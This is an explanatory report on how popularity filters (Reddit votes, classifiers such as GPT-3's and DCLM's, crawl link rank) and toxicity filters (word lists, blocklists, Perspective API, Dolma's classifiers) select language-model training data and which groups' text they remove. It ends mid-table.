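# Popularity and toxicity filters for language-model training data: what they remove, whom they leave out, and how they change models

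## What are these filters, and where do they act?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. Most of that collection usually comes from the web, and before training starts, developers discard most of the web text they gather. Popularity filters and toxicity filters are two common ways of choosing what to discard. A popularity filter keeps pages that people upvoted or linked to. A toxicity filter removes pages that a list of banned words, or a program that scores text, marks as abusive, obscene, sexual or hateful. The model learns nothing from a page that either filter discards.

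### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text and adjusts its internal numbers after each error. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, "filter" might be one token and "unfiltered" three. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its training data along with its models, assembled 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain the model family described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

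Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that guessed evenly among about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, which is the figure *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives for pure guessing in its experiments. The paper's best model trained on unfiltered web text reached 3.37, about as good as guessing evenly among 29 tokens.

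A base model is a model after pretraining and before post-training. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may produce another quiz question, because many web pages continue that way. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Popularity and toxicity filters shape the base model, but the public mostly uses models after post-training, which can hide or partly reverse effects of pretraining. An effect found in a base model may therefore be weaker or absent in the chatbot built on it.

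### From web page to training text

A 700-word review of a drag show on a personal blog would enter a training set through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages from which developers draw most open training collections. The archive stores the page as HTML, with menus, advertisements and a footer around the review, so a text-extraction program has to pick the review out. Common Crawl also offers a ready-made plain-text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, avoided that version because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate.

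Language identification comes next in many pipelines. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each one a score. The review might score 0.93 for "English". The developer picks a threshold, the score above or below which the filter removes a document. Olmo 3's developers kept pages scoring at least 0.65. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, report thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 in other English collections and note that a lower threshold can reduce the classifier's bias against minority dialects such as African American English.

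The next filters apply rules of thumb about the shape of the text. Typical rules discard pages with fewer than 50 words, or pages in which one repeated line makes up more than 30% of the document. The review passes these easily. A quality filter then keeps text that resembles a chosen set of good examples, and a chatty blog post may do less well. A toxicity filter poses a greater risk to this page, since a review of a drag show could easily contain a reclaimed slur and a joke about sex. Deduplication removes copies, so if another site had reposted the review, Olmo 3's procedure would keep only the most recently crawled version.

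Olmo 3's developers published what each cleaning step removed from an initial 252.6 billion documents:

| Cleaning step in *Olmo 3* | What it removes | Share of initial pool |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Known spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short or very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
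| Line clean-up | Documents left empty once boilerplate lines go | 2.8% |
| English classifier | Documents scoring below 0.65 for English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Documents with many suspect sentences | 3.7% |

That left 38.7 billion documents, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic, and repeated the best text up to seven times. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawl.

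The order of steps varies. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, give the usual sequence as quality filtering, deduplication and then toxicity filtering, while Albalak and colleagues observe that developers generally start with broad filters that need little compute. The order affects how much each step removes, so a removal rate for one step means little without knowing what ran before it. Olmo 3's English classifier seems to have removed very little, but it ran near the end, presumably after other rules had removed most foreign-language pages. When Mohri and colleagues ran an English filter alone on a sample of Common Crawl, it kept only 28.2% of the tokens.

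### Why developers discard so much

One reason is that raw web text is mostly junk, though rarely spam or pornography. The blocklist in Olmo 3 ran first, so its 0.9% is not low because other filters had already removed the blocked pages. Blocklists also removed small shares in other pipelines, with 0.26% of tokens in *FLUX* (2026) and, using a broader list, about 5.5% of documents in *CuraWeb* (2026). These are lower bounds on spam and pornography, because a blocklist catches only the addresses on it. Still, most of what pipelines remove is fragments, strings of symbols, repeated text and copies. Of the 184.9 billion documents CuraWeb started with, only 41.4 billion were distinct.

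The other reason for filtering is limited computing power. For its model Beam, the company Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages. After it removed exact copies, the English portion alone came to about 101 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, including code and science. A developer without the compute to train on the whole web has to choose part of it, and choosing at random gives worse results than filtering. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens, and those trained on filtered text beat those trained on a random sample across eight standard tasks. This advantage depends on compute being scarce. Mohri and colleagues found that large models trained for long enough on a fixed pool of text did better with no filter.

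The filters can still be inaccurate. Reflection checked a widely used set of shape rules against the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep, and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject. Rules for ordinary prose evidently fit equations and code badly. This isn't prejudice, but it shows that a crude rule can remove a lot of wanted text unnoticed unless someone checks.

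### A cheap signal in place of a judgement

Popularity filters can be direct or indirect. A direct filter uses real votes or links, for example by keeping pages that Reddit users shared and upvoted. An indirect filter uses a classifier trained on a sample of popular documents, and keeps documents that resemble the sample, whether or not they were popular themselves. Olmo 3's quality classifier is partly of this kind, because its examples of good text include posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, alongside conversations with chatbots. Other quality filters use Wikipedia or books as examples of good writing and have little to do with popularity.

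Toxicity filters are also either word lists or classifiers. Wang and colleagues adopt a common definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition concerns how a reader would react to a text in its setting, but a word list checks only how words are spelled.

Both types of filter thus replace a judgement about the text with something easy to measure (votes, links, offensive words). Training pools are too large for people to judge by hand. A person reading one page a minute would need about 480,000 years to get through Olmo 3's initial pool, while its developers cleaned and scored it for about $11,300 of rented computing, or less than five cents per million documents. People who build training sets often acknowledge that they define quality loosely. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents a collection of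 openly licensed text, describes the goal of cleaning as keeping high-quality text "under some notion of quality".

Filters that rely on easily computed signals make predictable mistakes. Popularity filters remove good pages that few people noticed, and toxicity filters produce false positives, which are removed documents that a careful reader would not call toxic. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence praising two characters in a story, a young lesbian and a drag queen who probably stands for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged the sentence, but human annotators would have kept it. Across the paper's hand-checked sample, the annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure is not an error rate for the web at large, because there were only two annotators and the researchers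 deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

The choice of threshold affects both how much abuse a filter misses and how many harmless pages it removes. For a Hindi collection, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) excluded every document with a toxicity score of 4 or more, which came to 498,892 out of 83.6 million. A threshold of 3 would have caught more abuse but also more harmless pages. The excluded documents were on average almost three times as long as the rest, so they made up 0.6% of the collection by count but 1.7% by tokens.

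The tradeoff between missing target documents and removing other documents is sharper for filters that aim to keep a whole subject, such as dangerous technical knowledge, out of a model. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as the subject to exclude and chose a threshold that caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. A threshold that balanced the two errors would have let through 15% of the medical documents, which was too many because a model picks up a subject quickly from even a few documents. Toxicity filters are instead meant to make a model less abusive, and developers may be content for it to know what an insult is, so results about one kind of filter should not be applied to the other.

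### Removal, behaviour and harm

Three claims about these filters need separate evidence: that a filter removes one group's text more often, that the model treats that group differently, and that people in the group suffer as a result. Critics of the filters often infer each claim from the one before it.

Unequal removal is the easiest to establish, because it takes only counting. Suppose a group writes 2% of the documents in a crawl, and a filter removes 60% of its documents and 40% of everyone else's. The group's share of the remaining documents falls to about 1.3%. Its share drops by only a third, even though it lost more than half its documents, because everyone else lost many too. Stranisci and colleagues didn't need to train a model for this kind of count, and they didn't train one. Their title refers to injustice, but they measured which sentences the systems flag.

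To show that a filter changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in the filter and compare them. Removing part of a group's text may make no measurable difference if enough of it remains. A model may also change considerably even when the filter affects every group equally. For instance, it may become worse at recognising insults because its training text contains few of them.

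A change in a model's behaviour is a harm only if it leaves someone worse off. A slightly higher loss on text in some dialect is a change in behaviour, and it becomes a harm if, for example, a speaker of that dialect gets worse answers to a medical question. Leaving text in the training data can also cause harm. Stranisci and colleagues asked their annotators what harm might come from keeping each sentence as well as from removing it, which is a fairer question than most audits ask.

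Representational harm occurs when a model depicts a group badly, as when its stories repeatedly make people of one nationality criminals. It differs from under-representation, which means that the training data contains too little of a group's text. That text can be *by* the group or *about* it. A filter that penalises a dialect removes text by its speakers, while one that reacts to the word "transgender" removes text about a topic, whoever wrote it. A filter can also reduce representational harm while worsening under-representation. Deleting thousands of pages of abuse aimed at a minority may leave a model with a kinder picture of that minority but fewer mentions of it. If the filter also deletes the minority's own forums, where members use the same words about themselves, the kinder picture will come mostly from outsiders.

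## How does a popularity filter choose pages?

Popularity can enter training data through votes, through classifiers trained on popular pages, and through the web archive itself, whose crawler favours well-linked sites. The training set of GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in 2020, involved all three.

### Votes on Reddit

OpenAI built a collection called WebText to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain that they first tried Common Crawl and found large amounts of unintelligible text. They wanted pages that people had picked out, but paying people to sort a whole crawl would have cost too much. Reddit's users had already done some of the sorting for free by posting links and voting on one another's posts.

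The researchers collected every outbound link from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), 45 million links in all. They extracted the text from the linked pages, removed duplicates, did some further cleaning, and dropped Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them. The remaining links, posted up to December 2017, yielded slightly more than 8 million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text.

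Reddit users voted on the post that linked to a page, rather than on the page itself. Radford and colleagues took karma only as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A page that nobody posted to Reddit could not be included, however good it was.

OpenAI released neither the text nor the code, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made an open copy, OpenWebText. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, they compared documents by their five-word sequences to find near-copies and deleted anything under 128 tokens. The copy has 8,013,769 documents and takes up 40 gigabytes, close to the original in size. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the contents are, because OpenAI never disclosed its cleaning rules.

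A second copy, OpenWebText2, extends the coverage to 2020 and to all languages. Its developers published a raw version with the Reddit data attached to every page, so other researchers can set a threshold other than 3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825-gibibyte open collection that includes OpenWebText2 as one of its 22 sources. The model saw OpenWebText2 twice during training, which raised its share from 7.6% of the raw text to 10% of the training mix.

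The Allen Institute's earlier collection, Dolma, also uses a cutoff of 3 votes, but applies it to the text of Reddit itself. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, started from 378 million posts and comments written between 2005 and 2023. They dropped comments with fewer than 3 net votes, comments under 500 characters, and anything deleted by its author or removed by a moderator. They also excluded 26,123 subreddits (the separate forums that make up Reddit) as banned or adult. The list includes any subreddit where more than 10% of posts carry an adult tag, so a sexual-health forum with one tagged post in eight would lose all its other posts too, whatever their votes. For computer code, they similarly dropped projects with few or no stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

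### What three votes measure

Soldaini and colleagues drop comments with low scores because such comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread and to have content that sets off emotional arguments. A comment's depth in a thread has little to do with its writing, though. Few people read replies that deep, so a careful correction there may get one point while a joke near the top gets hundreds.

The size of the community matters for the same reason. A Reddit post starts with one point from its own author, so a score of 3 takes two more upvotes. If each viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of upvoting a link and nobody downvotes it, the chance of at least two upvotes is about 9% with 500 viewers and 96% with 5,000. The page is the same in both cases, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the number of viewers. Timing has a similar effect, since a link posted at a quiet hour may drop out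 of view before many people see it.

Some evidence suggests that a post's words explain little of its score. *Rank over Class* (2020) trained several text classifiers, state of the art at the time, on 250,000 answers to online questions, then tested how well they predicted the upvotes of other answers. None beat random guessing. The paper attributes this to missing context, because a classifier given only the answer has no information about the question or who wrote the answer. Better classifiers might do better. *Talking to the crowd* (2015), which trained a program to predict which of two Reddit comments had more karma, notes that low-karma comments make up much of the data. One or two voters could therefore probably have moved many comments across a threshold of 3.

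Votes are still useful for the purpose Radford and colleagues had in mind. A page needs approval from only two strangers, but most machine-generated junk won't get even that. Problems arise when people treat the score as a ranking of page quality.

### From votes to resemblance

WebText was far too small for GPT-3, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and used the popular pages as examples of what to keep. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The researchers took examples of good text from WebText, Wikipedia and a set of books from the web, and used unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the contrast. A program split each document into words, assigned every word to a numbered bucket, and counted the words in each bucket.

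They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. It learns a weight for each bucket, positive if the bucket's words are more common in the good examples and negative if they are more common in the raw crawl. To score a new page, it multiplies each bucket's count by its weight and adds the results to get *z*. The score is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which lies between 0 and 1. Because the score depends on which words a page contains and how often, a page of falsehoods can score very high if it uses words that are common in the good examples.

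OpenAI never released this classifier. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt it from the description to run it on school newspapers, using 240 million words of good examples and as many from Common Crawl. The copy correctly identified which set a document came from 91.7% of the time on documents it had not seen. This doesn't measure how well it judged quality, because the Common Crawl set was a random sample that must have included plenty of good pages, all of which counted as negative examples.

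### GPT-3's sampling rule

Brown and colleagues chose pages partly at random, rather than keeping every page above a threshold. For each page with score *s*, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. They set the distribution's parameter, α, to 9.

The function they used comes from NumPy, a standard programming library, and its draws start at 0. The probability that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α. (The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, and with that version every page would pass.) Putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives the chance of keeping a page:

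P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^−9

A page that scores 0.9 is therefore kept with probability 1.1^−9, or about 42%. The table shows the probabilities for other scores, along with those for α = 3, a more lenient setting that Gao and colleagues chose for the Pile.

| Classifier score | Chance of keeping, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping, α = 3 (the Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
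| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Brown and colleagues added the randomness because they wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike their examples. They chose α to match the spread of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. How much variety survives depends on the pool. For example, if 10,000 of a million pages scored 0.9, 90,000 scored 0.5 and 900,000 scored 0.1, the rule would keep about 4,240 from the top group, 2,340 from the middle and 2,790 from the bottom. Low-scoring pages would still make up 30% of the result because the pool had so many of them. But a writer whose page scored 0.1 would have a 1 in 323 chance of having it kept, compared with more than 2 in 5 for a page that scored 0.9.

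Filtering and the removal of near-copies cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size. The paper reports that the re-weighting improved the model's loss on several kinds of text unlike the training examples, but gives no figures.

Reddit votes also affected GPT-3's training data directly. Although an enlarged WebText made up only 3.8% of the available tokens (19 billion of 499 billion), Brown and colleagues drew 22% of the training examples from it. Training went through that text almost three times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. Another 60% of the examples came from the crawl, whose pages the classifier had selected partly by their resemblance to WebText.

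### Other choices of good example

Later developers kept the method but trained the classifier on different examples. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues used only OpenWebText2 as examples of good text, so their classifier learned the difference between pages linked from Reddit and the rest of the crawl. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reused that design to build training sets with α from 1 to 8. At α = 1, even a page with a score of zero has a 50% chance of being kept.

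For LLaMA, its 2023 model family, Meta trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded those not classified as references. Wikipedia's volunteer editors add citations to support claims, so a citation suggests reliability more than a Reddit vote does. The filter also favours the kinds of source that those editors accept, such as newspapers and journals.

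DCLM (DataComp-LM) is a 2024 benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data, and its classifier has become a standard reference point. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that about half of the classifier's positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and responses for training assistants, and the rest come from the Reddit forum ELI5. DCLM's developers paired each ELI5 question with its highest-scoring answer, but only if the answer had at least 5 karma and the thread had at least three comments. They broke ties by taking the longest answer. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed basic cleaning.

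The classifier uses fastText, a program built for speed. It represents each word, and in DCLM's version each pair of neighbouring words, as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the document and turns the average into a score. DCLM's developers kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents, without randomly selecting any lower-scoring ones. When Mohri and colleagues applied the DCLM rules to a small sample of Common Crawl, 13% of the tokens remained after basic cleaning, and deduplication and the classifier together cut that to 2.1%.

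These classifiers and the shape rules that usually run before them remove different pages. When Soldaini and colleagues sorted Dolma's web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, 21.9% fell in the high group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the low one. Applying rules about length, repetition and punctuation left those proportions unchanged, so the low group contained more than the broken or repetitive text that such rules catch. Dolma's developers chose not to use this kind of classifier on their web pages, and they object to the name "quality filter" because they regard the criteria behind such filters as inherently ideological.

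### One community's taste, applied to the whole web

A rule based directly on Reddit votes applies only to pages that someone on Reddit came across. A classifier trained on those pages can score billions of others that no Reddit user saw, including parish newsletters, obituaries and tractor repair instructions. The classifier can reject even a much-loved page if it isn't written like the pages used for training.

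DCLM's classifier learns to distinguish popular ELI5 answers from ordinary web pages, which differ from them in subject, tone and layout as well as in merit. Its training data contains no unpopular ELI5 answers, so it doesn't learn what made the popular ones popular. Telling ELI5 answers from web pages is much easier than the task the classifiers failed at in *Rank over Class*, and high accuracy at it is little evidence that the votes were deserved.

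*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined which words most affect the score DCLM's classifier gives a page. "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "assistant." and "ELI5" itself are among the words that raise the score most, and "Comment", "Posted", "Re:" and "2012" are among those that lower it most. The same explanation therefore scores higher when laid out as a question and answer than as a blog post with a date at the top and readers' comments underneath. DCLM's developers knew about this problem. When they tried Wikipedia as the good example, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", at least one of which appears in 90% of articles, so that the classifier could not rely on them.

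The same paper compared the text that several methods selected from one pool of web pages. Reddit supplied at most about 0.06% of the characters in a random sample, but 0.53% in DCLM's selection, at least eight times as much. Physics Forums supplied 0.59%, and Slashdot, Stack Overflow and Hacker News, all popular with programmers, also ranked near the top. The fifteen leading sites together still made up less than 6% of the selected text. Most of the effect is on the other 94%, which comes from sites too small to make such a list. Among those sites, pages that read like a technical forum are more likely to be selected than pages that don't. Determining who writes in that style, and who uses Reddit, requires separate evidence.

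### Links and the crawl itself

Popularity also affects which pages reach Common Crawl. The archive's main crawl engineer, quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), calls its share of all web addresses "very, very small", contrary to the common belief that it contains the entire web. Each crawl covers about three billion pages. Common Crawl chooses which addresses to visit first mainly with a measure called harmonic centrality, but it also uses PageRank, the link-based score that made Google famous.

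Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to all the others. Common Crawl gives the formula as

H(*v*) = Σ 1/d(*v*, *u*)

where d(*v*, *u*) is the number of links on the shortest path between site *v* and another site *u*, and the sum runs over every other site. In a miniature web of 111 sites, a hub with ten direct neighbours and a hundred sites two links away scores 10 + 100/2 = 60. A blog connected only to that hub has the hub at distance one, the other nine neighbours at two and the hundred outer sites at three. It scores 1 + 9/2 + 100/3, or about 39. One link from a central site thus brings even an obscure blog much closer to the centre, but a blog with no links from outside stays at the edge or goes undiscovered.

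PageRank instead passes importance along links, so a site scores highly when important sites link to it. Spammers can inflate a site's score by building thousands of pages that link to one another, and Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because it is harder to manipulate this way. Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality since 2017, when it published a map of 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links between them and used the resulting ranking to decide where to extend the crawl (Common Crawl, 2017). According to a post on Common Crawl's blog, the crawler also visits higher-ranked sites more often.

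This measures popularity more loosely than votes do. The ranking applies to whole hosts or domains, so an excellent essay on an obscure site ranks no higher than anything else there. The map also counts every type of link, including those that load images, fonts and code, so a company that serves fonts to a million websites ranks highly even if nobody has recommended it.

Link rank seems to do little good as a filter on pages already in the archive. DCLM's developers divided their cleaned pages into five groups by the PageRank of the host and trained a small model on each. Each model was slightly worse than one trained on a random sample of all five groups, and performance did not improve steadily from the least linked group to the most linked. The experiment couldn't test pages that the crawler had never fetched, which are missing from every collection built on Common Crawl, however its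 developers filter it.

### From votes to educational value

Some recent collections still use votes. Olmo 3's developers included ELI5 posts among their good examples in 2025, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification*, from September 2026, still describes DCLM's classifier among current methods for scoring data. Other developers have dropped votes. The best-known case is FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the web collection introduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Its developers asked a language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings, and used it to select from the remaining pages. The classifiers for mathematics and code in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) use examples chosen by subject, taken from an existing mathematics collection and the documentation of software packages.

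*Predictive Data Selection* offers another alternative, called PreSelect. Its good examples are documents on which a model's loss best predicts how capable the model is, and a fastText classifier then looks for similar pages. Because the paper ran all these methods on the same pool, its figures show how much depends on the choice of example:

| Method | Good examples | Average length of selected pages | Share from English Wikipedia | Other leading sites |
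|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | None | about 3,500 characters | 0.36% | Issuu, The Guardian, FanFiction.net |
| DCLM | ELI5 answers and assistant-style text | 2,500 | 0.44% | Physics Forums, Mathematics Stack Exchange, Reddit |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages a language model rated educational | 5,100 | 0.85% | Wikisource, Reference.com, Britannica |
| PreSelect | Pages whose loss predicts ability | 4,000 | 3.12% | FanFiction.net, Nifty, Literotica |

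Educational scoring still uses a classifier to extend a small set of judgements to the whole web, but the judgements come from a language model instead of Reddit voters. That model probably learned its idea of good writing partly from text that earlier filters had selected. A page that is valuable for reasons other than teaching, such as a diary or a comic monologue, may do worse under educational scoring than under a vote.

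Nifty and Literotica, which publish erotic fiction, each have several times the share of PreSelect's selection that they have of the random sample. Neither is among DCLM's fifteen leading sites. A developer who chose pages by PreSelect's measure and then ran a toxicity filter would probably remove many of these sites' pages.

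## How does a toxicity filter choose what to remove?

A toxicity filter may remove an erotic story or a newspaper's report of a hate crime, depending on what it checks. The simplest filters match words or web addresses. Others use a classifier or a language model to score the text. The methods differ in the examples they are based on, what their scores mean, and how much text they assess at once.

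### Word lists

A word-list filter needs no training. A program checks each page for exact matches and returns yes or no. The best-known example is the filter for C4, the cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google made for its T5 model. Its developers removed every document that contained even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Toxicity of the Commons*). The developers of ROOTS, a multilingual collection, used a milder rule that removed texts with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam.

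Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that word lists miss hateful pages whose writers avoid the listed words, and remove pages that use those words in scholarship or argument. The lists can also contain strange entries. Ngo and colleagues had to make sure that the public list of bad words they adapted didn't remove mentions of people as "asian" or "canadian".

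The choice of word list affects what kind of text a filter removes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran two lists over the same samples of Common Crawl. With the list used for C4, the most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". With a list drawn from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, they were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". The first list mostly matches sexual text, but also the name Dick. The second matches talk about race, but also wedding announcements that contain "married to". Older text causes further errors. Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, all referring to a female dog or another animal.

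### Lists of blocked sites

A blocklist removes everything on a listed site, regardless of its content. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the example of RefinedWeb, the web collection behind the Falcon models, whose developers compiled their list of addresses partly by machine. The developers used the list only to block adult sites, and avoided classifiers, except for identifying languages, because they feared adding bias. They later measured the toxicity of the filtered data and found it about as high as in the Pile.

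That is to be expected from a list aimed at pornography. Arnett and colleagues, who report that FineWeb and Meta's Llama 3 also used blocklists, note that the method does not directly address other offensive text. The figures in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. The researchers had a language model label a million pages each from Common Crawl and FineWeb. Harmful sexual content made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl pages and 0.9% of the FineWeb pages. Hate, misinformation, illegal activity and self-harm were all more common in FineWeb, some slightly and others considerably. Some of that increase probably comes from FineWeb's other filters, which remove many shopping pages and so raise the share of everything else.

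DeepMind used SafeSearch, the tool that hides explicit results in Google's search engine, to filter training data for Gopher, a 2021 model. Arnett and colleagues describe it, too, as mainly a pornography filter. SafeSearch is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check which examples it learned from or what its scores mean.

### Classifiers trained on rated comments

Perspective API is a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A program sends it a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, plus separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and the like. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections, but researchers soon found other uses for it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) sorted 223 papers by how they used the service, and 29 used it to filter pretraining data.

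*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw made the training data for its main model. Jigsaw paid workers on Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The comments included some from discussions among Wikipedia editors. Workers saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, so they couldn't tell an insult from a joke between friends.

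Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity is the common one given earlier, which requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive someone away. The raters' instructions used "or" instead, so a comment could count as toxic for rudeness alone, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. They also note that Jigsaw never documented who the raters were.

The service has since moved to a newer model, which Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. They trained it on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them in English. They took the texts from comments that websites had sent to the service and translated them into other languages. The model reads raw bytes instead of words, which helps it handle deliberate misspellings and emoji.

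Early versions of Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where most comments that named a race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. Because people often use such words in abuse, the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity, which can happen even if raters label every comment correctly. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by adding Wikipedia articles containing the words as examples of non-toxic text. It did this for 51 identity terms that its staff picked by hand, so the correction didn't cover terms they hadn't thought of.

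### What a score of 0.8 means

A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A crude insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that many readers miss. The labels in Jigsaw's public training data also reflect how many readers found a comment toxic. Between three and ten people usually rated each comment, and if seven out of ten called it toxic, a classifier should ideally predict 70%, as VentureBeat explains in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*.

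Hartmann and colleagues argue that in practice the scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, or to any other real-world quantity. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of texts in which half were toxic, and web text is nothing like that. Suppose the scores were exactly right for the half-toxic set, and a developer applied them to a crawl in which 2% of sentences are toxic. For a sentence with score *s*, the odds of being toxic would be

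*s*/(1 − *s*) × 0.02/0.98

A score of 0.8 gives odds of about 0.082, or a 7.5% probability that the sentence is toxic. Even a score of 0.99 gives only 67%. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.8, expecting four out of five sentences with that score to be toxic, would be badly mistaken. The scores are easy to misread. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, took a score above 0.5 to mean that a text was more likely than not to be harmful.

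The same threshold can also remove different text from one year to the next, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that researchers use to elicit toxic text from models. When a later version of Perspective scored the same openings, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number counted as toxic by 49%.

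Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that isn't in Jigsaw's documentation. For the 700-word drag show review described earlier, that is roughly the first 85 words. To score a whole page, a developer has to split it into pieces and decide how to combine their scores. Mendu and colleagues used 500-character pieces and kept the highest score.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has improved, and it is not offering help moving to a replacement. After Perspective closes, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun a filter based on it or check what the filter removed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers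 will still be able to compare those scores with other classifiers'.

### Dolma's sentence classifiers

For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained their own fastText classifiers on an earlier set of rated comments from Jigsaw, one for hate and one for "NSFW" content (text unsuitable for work, mostly sexual). The classifiers score each sentence separately, and the filter deletes any that score above the threshold but keeps the rest of the page.

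Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, a thousand times stricter, removed only about five times as much (29.1–34.9%). Small test models generally did better on standard tasks with the stricter threshold, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target size.

Toxicity classifiers often flag different sentences for removal. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared three on the same Common Crawl samples. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and Profanity-check, an open-source program, flagged 2,155. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective did, but only 35.8% of those Dolma's classifier did. A developer who reports only that they used "a toxicity classifier" therefore tells readers little about what was removed.

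### Why long pages are at greater risk

A classifier that rarely errs on single sentences can still remove many harmless pages. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of clean sentences, and one flag removes the whole page. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing a clean page of *n* sentences is

1 − 0.995^*n*

The chance of removal is about 10% for a page of 20 sentences, 39% for 100 sentences and 92% for 500. The filter would almost always remove a long essay or a book chapter, but would usually keep a short product description. The same chances apply to a word list if a banned word appears in a harmless sense in one sentence out of 200.

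Deleting only the flagged sentences avoids this, since a clean page of 100 sentences loses half a sentence on average. But it leaves more abuse behind. The table also includes a 100-sentence page with ten hateful sentences, and we assume the classifier catches half of those ten.

| Rule | Clean page of 100 sentences | Page with ten hateful sentences |
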